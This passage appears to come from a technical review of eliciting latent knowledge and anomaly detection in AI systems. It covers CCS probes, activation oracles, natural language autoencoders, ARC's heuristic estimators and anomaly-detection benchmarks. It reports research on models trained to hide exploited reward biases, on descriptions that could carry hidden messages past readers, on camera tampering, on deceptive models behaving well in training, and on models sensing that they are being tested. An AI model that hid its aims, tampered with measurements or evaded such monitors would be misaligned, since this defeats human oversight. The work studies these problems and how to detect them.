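The probe's final answer averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so the first row gives "yes" a probability of 0.85. The last row has the same loss, but its answer is that cats are not mammals. Minimizing the loss can therefore separate the questions into two groups, but it doesn't determine which group has the answer "yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two assignments was more accurate, though they also describe a way to choose between them without labels.

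"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on average, leaving out one model whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The models' own outputs were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of what the activations contained.

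A test more relevant to ELK began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA's activations was 83.8% with the wrong answers in the prompt, compared with 82.1% without them. In this model at least, CCS was reading something that the misleading examples did not change.

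### Alice's opinion

Properties other than truth can also satisfy the CCS loss. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that any yes-or-no property of a question satisfies it perfectly. For example, if a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions containing the letter z, and the reverse for all others, both terms of the loss are zero. They also show that if the loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically, one can change an imperfect probe's answers to any others without changing the loss. One does this by replacing each probability p with 1 − p wherever the answer should change.

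The proofs show that such probes exist as functions, but a simple probe might not be able to compute them from the activations, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, most prominently on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in data could tell positive reviews from negative ones without the added words, but accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the words were present. The standard methods separated the texts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

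In the next experiment, they inserted a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. A different model, trained to follow instructions, gave an equally clear result only when Alice stated her view several times.

They also tried a version in which Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. In the prompt, she sorts other texts by topic correctly, except that she deliberately mislabels those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but classified other topics well. The other two methods usually gave the right answer.

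A probe that reports Alice's opinion resembles ARC's human simulator in that both state what somebody believes and are right whenever that person is right. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem, because adding more consistency conditions won't exclude a simulated person whose beliefs are consistent. Burns had suggested elsewhere that a model might have only a few truth-like features, which people could go through one by one. Farquhar and colleagues think there could be many, since representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

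However, a probe that tracks Alice's opinion is easier to rule out than the human simulator. Her opinion was random, so a probe that predicted it would have a high loss on correct labels, and labelled probes did work well in all these experiments. The human simulator, by contrast, matches every label that people can supply. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may not have found a belief at all. When Alice's opinion is in the text, a probe could be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one she used.

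The experiments still undermine the original argument for CCS. CCS and a standard method that ignores consistency gave the same answers more often than their accuracies would predict, which suggests that the consistency loss contributes little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, CCS depends on the most prominent remaining difference reflecting knowledge. It often does, but it can reflect a random word instead.

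### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Whether probes trained on labels can do better depends on how they behave on examples nobody has labelled. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, so he is right about Berlin and wrong about Sydney. In addition problems, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Mallen and colleagues made twelve such datasets and trained eight models separately on each, which gave 96 quirky models.

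Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn either one. The two can differ on Bob's prompts, so testing there shows which one the probe learned. To imitate a situation where people can check only simple cases, they also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A hard question might be about a small town instead of a large city, or the sum of two large numbers.

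They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true example than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. They compared each probe with a floor, the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts:

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

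When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In the harder test, the best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

| Method | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on "yes" and "no" versions of each question | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
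| Labelled probe on the question alone | Alice's easy ones | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The last row is surprising because CCS was attractive for its ability to learn from questions nobody could label, yet giving it those questions made it much worse. One advantage of CCS was that it rarely learned to follow the model's output. Labelled probes sometimes did this when they read later layers, so Mallen and colleagues chose an early layer that already gave good results on the training questions. This rule doesn't use Bob's answers, so someone could apply it in practice.

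The averages include some weak results. On a set of science questions, the best method recovered only 40% of the gap. For one model, varying the wording of the questions reduced CCS's share from 67% to about zero, while the best method that used labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

Within these limits, the results support optimism about interpretability. A probe of this kind has one weight for each activation it reads, or a few thousand in models of this size. That is an extremely short translation compared with billions of parameters, whereas ARC's worst case requires a very long one for a familiar concept. The probe still worked on harder questions and when the output was wrong. But Mallen and colleagues mostly changed the models very lightly, by training a small set of additional weights. The models could probably answer many of the questions before the training that introduced Bob, and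 may have learned only to override their answers. A network that had learned to predict something else from the beginning might store its knowledge in a form that is harder to read.

The test also can't separate the direct translator from every human simulator. It shows that a probe didn't imitate Bob or the model's output. But a probe that read what a well-informed person would say would get the same score as one that read the truth, because well-informed people can answer all these questions. Mallen and colleagues chose such questions because they needed correct answers to compare with the probe's.

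### A secret word

More recent work has studied models that keep something secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Neither the training data nor the prompt contained the word, so the model had to infer it during training. The researchers tried to discover the word by questioning the model and by using two interpretability tools, the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens shows which words the model would output if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. The sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

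Both approaches found the word, and the researchers could check the answer exactly because they had chosen it. But since questioning the model was enough to reveal the word, the test doesn't show that anyone needs to look inside the model. The word was also an ordinary one in the model's vocabulary, so the test involved almost no ontology mismatch.

### Activation oracles

Each property needs its own trained probe. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues instead train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. This model is very close to the reporter described in ARC's 2021 report, and it supports ARC's view that interpretability and fine-tuning are closely related.

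The training data consist of conversations with questions whose answers the researchers know, a collection of yes-or-no classification tasks, and ordinary text. For the text, the oracle receives some activations and predicts the words that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so the text can be very varied.

It could also teach the oracle to behave like a human simulator. If the oracle can work out from the activations what text the model has read, it could answer most questions by saying what a reader would conclude from that text. This strategy isn't enough for one of the tests, in which the oracle has to describe information that fine-tuning put into a model and that the text doesn't mention. The oracle saw no activations from fine-tuned models in training. The researchers can check its answers because they know what the fine-tuning added. But they can describe the added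 information in plain words from the start, so this test doesn't involve concepts that people lack.

Other researchers have since reported weaknesses in activation oracles. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, gave a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. Some of the oracles trained most on reconstructing text did not answer the question and instead attempted to reproduce the preceding words. The researchers used a minimal training recipe, which probably made these problems worse. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces problems to the conversation data and the text-prediction task. Its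 remedies include better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text written by the model under study.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside the model instead of a separate reader. The persona can use the model's internal state directly, so nobody has to extract it.

### Descriptions that another model can turn back into activations

An oracle may guess a plausible answer from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, avoid this by asking no question. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a small error. They report the result as a share of the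 variation in the activations:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always returning the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This is close to the most common winning idea in ARC's 2022 contest. ARC objected that the descriptions could carry hidden messages, and something similar appeared in early experiments at Anthropic. When both models started as plain copies of the model under study, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin by training the first model to write summaries like those another Claude model produces. To test for hidden messages, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only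 slightly worse. The researchers still think hidden messages would probably appear with enough further training.

Paraphrasing wouldn't expose the harder kind of code that ARC described, which relies on false but consistent details. The descriptions contain many false details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records falsely claimed that the text mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Removing a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim related to the subject increased it more than removing an unrelated false claim. The second model can infer roughly what the text is about from the wrong chronicle, so the claim can earn a reward despite being false. These differences were noisy, and nothing suggests a deliberate code, but they show why a good reconstruction is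 weak evidence that any particular sentence is true.

Claims about the text are easy to check by reading it. Those about broad themes are more reliable than those about specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply the same rules of thumb to claims about what the model is thinking, but tested them only on claims about the text.

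A model's beliefs are harder to check, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe them directly. They studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 could tell that it was being tested when it didn't say so. They ran the autoencoder on 50 words from each response and counted the response if any of the resulting descriptions mentioned a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, and it rose and fell as expected when they altered the activations to make the model more or less suspicious. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, although it doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On one evaluation, the autoencoder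 found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

The researchers could check a planted secret more directly. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in the systems used to reward language models, such as liking chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model to an AI auditor and tasked it with finding the underlying cause of the model's behaviour. With the autoencoder, the auditor could succeed without access to the training data, and the descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

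The result depended on which layer the autoencoders read. Descriptions from a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never connected them with the reward systems, and an auditor who had only those descriptions would have had no sign that something was missing. The planted idea also came from English documents, and the describing model began as a copy of the model under study, so it could put the idea into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be "unverbalizable". They mention a model with a hidden trigger that the model itself may be unable to describe, although other methods can detect it. This is a practical version of ARC's worry, since a tool that describes activations in ordinary language could omit such information while describing everything else correctly.

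### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues describe a tool that doesn't train a reader. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the words the model produces, now or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 texts, so that it reflects what the activation tends to make the model say in general. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the calculation is:

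J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

score of each word = U × J × (activations at this layer)

The model uses a fixed table, U, to turn its final activations into scores for words. The highest-scoring words serve as a description of the activation. For example, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers while a model silently computed 3² − 2 and copied an unrelated sentence.

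Gurnee and colleagues tested these readings by changing the activations behind them. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer". They replaced the component for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model said that it had been thinking of rugby. In a larger experiment, they divided the full set of activations associated with a concept into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The expressible part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Few tools for reading activations are supported by such direct evidence that the model uses what they find.

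They also tested the lens on the Haiku model with the invented Oxford study. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the prompt had nothing to do with either, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly words like "chat" and "assistant".

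One experiment is particularly relevant to ELK because the model used knowledge that the lens doesn't detect. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" did appear. The model used the fact both times, but only the question led it to represent the fact in a form ready to be put into words. Anthropic also reports, in its summary of the work, that models can still recall simple facts and use correct grammar when researchers suppress the part of the activations that the lens reads.

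So an empty reading is no reason to conclude that a model doesn't know something. This matters for the vault, where the predictor might use information about the theft to forecast the footage without ever being about to mention the theft. The lens also names only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it lists them without showing how they are related. It sometimes produces words that Gurnee and colleagues can't interpret. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a short name, or real content that they fail to recognise. Alien concepts and faults in the tool would presumably both produce words like these.

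### Where known answers run out

None of these experiments tests ontology mismatch. Every correct answer was a fact that people could state beforehand, such as a sum, a word or a planted aim. This was necessary for checking the results, but it also means a reader could pass by reporting what a knowledgeable person would say. The closest test of knowledge beyond the labeller's is to train a reader on novices' judgments and check its answers with experts. Mallen and colleagues compare their easy and hard questions to this design. The design shows whether a method can go beyond what the novices know, but the experts share most of the novices' concepts.

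Language models are also a favourable case for these tests. They learned mainly from text that people wrote, so they are likely to represent human concepts and connect them with words. ARC's predictor learns from camera footage and actions, and nothing in its training requires a word for "diamond". The short translations that probes find in language models may therefore say little about a network trained on sensors. Researchers also can't estimate the amount of alien knowledge from what current tools fail to capture. If an autoencoder explains 70% of the variance in the activations, the other 30% could be grammar, bookkeeping or noise. Even a small share of the variance can carry an important fact, because variance measures only the size of a signal.

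Researchers could deliberately create a mismatch in a fully known world, as ARC's Game of Life example suggests. They would train a network to predict a grid of cells, and label objects using only the coarse totals that an imagined observer sees. They could then check against the exact state of the grid whether a reporter trained on those labels finds the real objects or repeats the observer's mistakes. By making the objects larger, they could also gradually lengthen the correct translation and see at what length, if any, training begins to produce the human simulator instead.

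## How mechanistic anomaly detection has fared in theory and in tests

The experiments on language models relied on facts that people already knew. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output that arises for a different reason than it did on trusted data, could in principle work without such facts. It needs a definition of a reason, a way to find reasons in a large network, and a way to tell whether a reason still applies to a new input. ARC has worked on these problems since 2022, mostly in theory. Other researchers have meanwhile used ordinary statistics to build detectors without such a definition.

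### Heuristic arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to define explanations in terms of heuristic arguments. A proof settles a question for good, whereas a heuristic argument supports a best guess that later arguments can change. The basic step is to treat two events as independent until someone points out a connection:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

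The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but one can still estimate how many there are below a million. That range contains 78,498 primes, so a random number x in it has about a 7.85% chance of being prime, and so does x + 2. If these events are independent, both numbers are prime about 0.616% of the time, which gives an estimate of 6,162 pairs.

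The events are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Larger divisors have the opposite effect. For example, 3 never divides both x and x + 2, so more pairs contain a multiple of 3 than independence would suggest. Together, the corrections for these larger divisors multiply the estimate by about 0.66.

| Arguments considered | Estimated twin primes below a million |
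|---|---|
| Independence only | 6,162 |
| Also: x + 2 is odd whenever x is | 12,324 |
| Also: the effects of 3, 5, 7 and so on | 8,136 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The argument about odd numbers is valid, but on its own it makes the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, however good. This complicates an automatic search for explanations, which can't discard an argument just because it moved the estimate away from the truth.

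An estimate can also be completely wrong. For pairs of consecutive numbers, assuming independence again gives about 6,162 pairs of primes below a million, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 took account of chance but not of this connection between the numbers.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. They list six properties it should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should accept proofs as arguments, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. When no argument connects two quantities,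 it should estimate their product by multiplying its estimates of each.

A simple estimator can easily violate these requirements. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. An estimator that takes the midpoint between the provable limits assigns 1/2 to each, so its estimates add up to 2. The presumption of independence would give 1/4 each. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

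In the vault example, an estimator given no arguments would treat the images from two cameras as unrelated and estimate that they almost never agree. An explanation of their agreement is a set of arguments about the predictor that raises this estimate to the rate seen on trusted data. A program would then check whether the same arguments explain the agreement on a new input.

This assumes that there is always an explanation to find. ARC calls this assumption the no-coincidence principle. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* states it as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it to the estimator. As informal evidence, Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than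 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal definition people can accept a bad argument for a conclusion they already believe.

### Finding explanations and telling them apart

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three parts: defining explanations, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case arises from a given explanation. ARC was somewhat optimistic about the definition and the check, and expected significant progress within six months. It gave no simple reason to think finding explanations was feasible, and called this the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

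ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines the check, using the November 2022 post's example of a test that both primes and Carmichael numbers pass, known as the Fermat test. A number n without repeated prime factors always passes if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime satisfies this trivially, since its only prime factor is itself. The Carmichael number 561 satisfies it through a series of coincidences:

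561 = 3 × 11 × 17

560 ÷ 2 = 280, 560 ÷ 10 = 56, 560 ÷ 16 = 35

Suppose people know only the Fermat test, and ask an AI system for a large prime with a property that is rare among primes and common among composite numbers. The system may well return a Carmichael number. In the same way, a search for plans whose footage shows a safe diamond may return one that tampers with the cameras. A detector could not help if nobody had an efficient way to tell the two mechanisms apart.

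Better tests for primes exist. The Miller–Rabin test checks the remainders of a series of powers, each the square root of the one before. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 and 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560. But 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 must be composite.

So the example isn't a true counterexample, but it is still a problem for ARC because people knew the Fermat test long before they had these better tests. A general method for turning the Fermat test into a better one would have to find, without using any facts about numbers, something people learned only in the 1970s. The whole detector depends on the assumption that "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable", and Christiano guessed that there was perhaps only a 20% chance that a formal version of it is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

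ARC argues that if the assumption is false, and no efficient program can recognise tampering from the predictor's computation, then interpretability and trained reporters fail too. A researcher couldn't recognise the tampering however well she understood the network, and a reporter couldn't learn the honest answer even if training rewarded it. Christiano resists the objection that ELK doesn't require an answer here because the predictor doesn't "know" about the tampering. He argues that a capable system could still cause a disaster, and that "knowledge" is too vague to settle the matter.

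ARC describes three alternatives for that case. People could make tampering harder than the intended task. They could protect the sensors well enough that only a system deliberately trying to tamper would succeed, then look for signs of an attempt in the system that proposes plans. Or they could define what it means for a model to understand its situation, and check that it does. All three require assuming something about tampering beyond its having an unusual cause. Christiano also says the problem may remain manageable for a long time, perhaps even for fairly superhuman systems, so one strange counterexample might matter only to people who want a worst-case guarantee.

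### Matolcsi's objections

In May 2025, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity, published a sequence of posts on obstacles to ARC's research programme. ARC announced the posts on its own site. His main worry about anomaly detection was that nobody had any idea what a working algorithm would look like. He also doubted that anyone could distinguish tampering from harmless novelty.

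Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the vault's AI system builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond falls back into place and the cameras record it correctly. The trusted data contains no such battle, so a detector might flag the plan even though the diamond is safe. Matolcsi expected false alarms even when a robber used a different kind of drill, while his former colleagues thought only stranger events would cause them. He admitted that this disagreement may not mean much without an algorithm to discuss.

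ARC's proposal for such cases was based on the idea that tampering fails when only half of it is done. Suppose a plan tampers with two cameras, using one action for each. A program randomly deletes about half the plan's actions and uses the predictor to forecast what the cameras would then show. Half the time, exactly one of the two tampering actions survives, so one camera shows a diamond and the other doesn't. The chance that ten independent attempts all miss this is about one in a thousand. If the plan actually protects the diamond, deleting actions may let the robber take it, but both cameras would show the empty pedestal.

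Matolcsi liked the idea but described several cases where it fails:

- The AI system might hire people to tamper with the cameras. If the program deletes the action of hiring them, neither camera is affected, so the images still agree.
- A robber might try to tamper with the cameras while the AI system defends them. Deleting half the defence leaves some cameras exposed, so the program flags an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.
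- The program might delete parts of an explanation instead of actions, which could deal with the hired people. But an explanation of an honest plan relies on facts such as gravity being constant, and it isn't clear what the predictor should forecast without them.

He also pointed out that deleting actions needs no theory of explanations. Researchers could alter the inputs or add noise to the activations and look for inconsistent forecasts, and he encouraged such experiments. This is a reasonable criticism of ARC's programme, but it also makes deleting actions more useful, because people could try it without solving ARC's other problems.

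ARC often studied an easier case in which the meaning of "anomaly" is clear. It assumed a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one trained to do the same tasks, and counted any disagreement between them as an anomaly. The detector has to run about as fast as the untrusted model, so it can't simply run the trusted one. Matolcsi saw no way to use the trusted model. In chess, for example, the trusted model might search every possible continuation, while the fast model chooses moves in a single pass through a network. The two might often agree even if no part of one computation corresponds to any part of the other.

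Matolcsi also shares Varma's worry that a deceptive model behaves well in training and betrays people later for the same reason. Christiano's reply to Varma depended on the model always deciding to behave well during training. Matolcsi points out that the model may have done small harmful things in training unnoticed, so that its decision varies within the trusted data. ARC's rule for ignoring a small share of bad reasons might still cover this, but only if the harmful acts were rare enough and people had a reliable upper bound on how often they happened.

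*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account published by ARC in 2026, replies to Matolcsi's posts only in general terms, noting that they came out before much of what ARC now considers central. That is true of ARC's work on estimation, but the account's assessment of the state of anomaly detection is at least as pessimistic as Matolcsi's.

### From anomalies to estimates

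During 2025, ARC reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this would be useful. Suppose developers have a second system that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They want to train the model until catastrophes are extremely rare, but random testing would then almost never find one.

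Knowing the network's structure could make the probability of rare failures easier to estimate. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find such an output, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the conditions separately. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this part of ARC's work, Hilton (2025) argued that rare failures matter because they can become common when circumstances change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

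ARC calls its main conjecture the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an explanation π, roughly no longer than the network's own parameters, that lets an estimator do as well as random sampling in the same time. If sampling uses 1/ε² runs, the requirement is:

average squared error ≤ ε² × (average variance of the output)

With ε = 0.01, for example, sampling uses 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25, so the estimator's typical error can be at most 0.005. To stop π from containing the answer, ARC requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

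The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the idea is that the estimator derives its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose there is a simple reason to expect a network's average output over its 2ⁿ possible inputs to be 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would return 100/2ⁿ, counting only the tested inputs. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the other inputs also produce 1.

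Based on the no-coincidence principle, ARC hopes that such reasons exist for computer programs as well as for numbers. One of its examples is a reversible circuit, which maps N-bit strings to N-bit strings without giving any two the same output. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of the strings, the probability that it leaves all of them unchanged is 1/(2ᴺ)!. For only four bits, that is about one in 21 trillion. If a circuit does leave every string unchanged, we should therefore expect a structural reason, perhaps that its second half undoes its first half. ARC also expects a structural reason when a neural network's average output is far from what ARC's estimators predict for random networks.

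ARC reported methods that compete with sampling for several mathematical problems and for networks with random weights, and partial progress on a two-layer network with one trained layer. By 2026, its method for random networks was more efficient than sampling, and ARC had started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms. Trained networks are much harder. In comments on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano said that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of very small trained models, would be a huge milestone.

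ARC still counts anomaly detection among its goals but now works mostly on other things. *Competing with sampling* mentions it only briefly, as another use for mechanistic estimates. The personal account of 2026 lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to that account, nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture or found serious evidence for it, although many at ARC remain optimistic.

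Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, still believes that explanations will help people train systems to care about the causes of what they observe. He hasn't spent much time on this recently because he thinks finding explanations at all is the harder problem. He thinks good explanations very likely exist for all computational phenomena, but that people have a less than 50% chance of finding them for neural networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary.

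The new plan postpones the problem of the vault but does not solve it. An estimator could predict how likely an investigation of the model's actions would be to find something terribly wrong. But if the model can deceive the investigators, the estimate will be low even when the diamond is gone. Christiano acknowledges this. To deal with it, ARC would have to define the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain patterns in the observations, and he says his thoughts on how to do so are far from complete.

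### Tests on language models

Experimenters can test detectors without a general definition of a reason by building cases in which they know when the reason changes. In 2023, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues published *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, a set of tasks from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. As Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose describe it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), the benchmark includes generated stories with questions about them. Each question has a true answer and a "measurement", which comes from a rule that is sometimes wrong. Researchers get a trusted set whose measurements are known to be correct, and have to detect false measurements elsewhere.

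This is close to the vault example, with measurements in place of the camera footage. But Roger and colleagues mainly tried to train models to follow the truth instead of the faulty measurement, whereas an anomaly detector leaves the model unchanged and only raises an alarm. One of the benchmark's harder tasks is about whether functions in code are correct.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested anomaly detectors on the quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and use a faulty rule for Bob. Each detector trains only on Alice's questions and should then flag Bob's. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a simple technique had reached an average AUROC of 0.95, and nearly 0.99 on the datasets where the models had learned Bob's rule most strongly.

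In these models, though, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by noticing a different name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for those who behave like Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind, so even the normal test questions differed from the trusted training questions. This made detection harder on almost every dataset, and often much harder.

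They tried many ways of describing what happens inside the model. The simplest uses the activations directly. Another estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head's activation were replaced by its average, and a variant estimates the change in a probe's output instead. They also used features from a sparse autoencoder and from a normalizing flow, a model that transforms activations so that their distribution has a standard shape.

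A scoring rule then turns these numbers into one measure of how unusual an input is. The main one is the Mahalanobis distance. If x is a list of activations, and μ and Σ are the average and the covariances on the trusted data, then:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The covariances describe which activations usually rise and fall together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The values (2, 2) fit the usual pattern and have a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1. The values (2, −2) are just as far from the average in ordinary distance, but they break the pattern, so their Mahalanobis distance is about 8.9. The other common rule, the local outlier factor, compares the density of the trusted data around the new input with the density around its neighbours.

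The table gives the average AUROC over the datasets for detectors that had seen no examples from the test. Johnston and colleagues ran some of these detectors on only one of their two models.

| What the detector measures | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects on the model's answer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
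| Effects on the model's answer | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of features never active on trusted data | Not tested | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | Not tested | 0.737 |
| Probe for common misconceptions | Probe's own score | 0.642 | Not tested |
| Answers to reworded questions | Change in the answer | 0.506 | Not tested |

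The more elaborate measurements add little. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, EleutherAI's 2024 summary, also found that none of its new methods consistently did better than methods that use only activations. Detectors that judged a whole batch of test inputs together did better than those that judged them one at a time. In the 2025 experiments, the best of these batch detectors scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This approach needs a set of test inputs that already includes anomalies, so it could help people reduce a recurring fault but would be too late to prevent a catastrophe that happens once.

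The averages also hide large differences between datasets, which the next table shows by averaging over detectors. On three of the datasets, Llama did not learn to treat the two kinds of names differently, so detectors had nothing to find.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
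| Hemispheres | 0.804 | Not learned |
| Inference from one sentence to another | 0.736 | Not learned |
| Science questions | 0.524 | Not learned |
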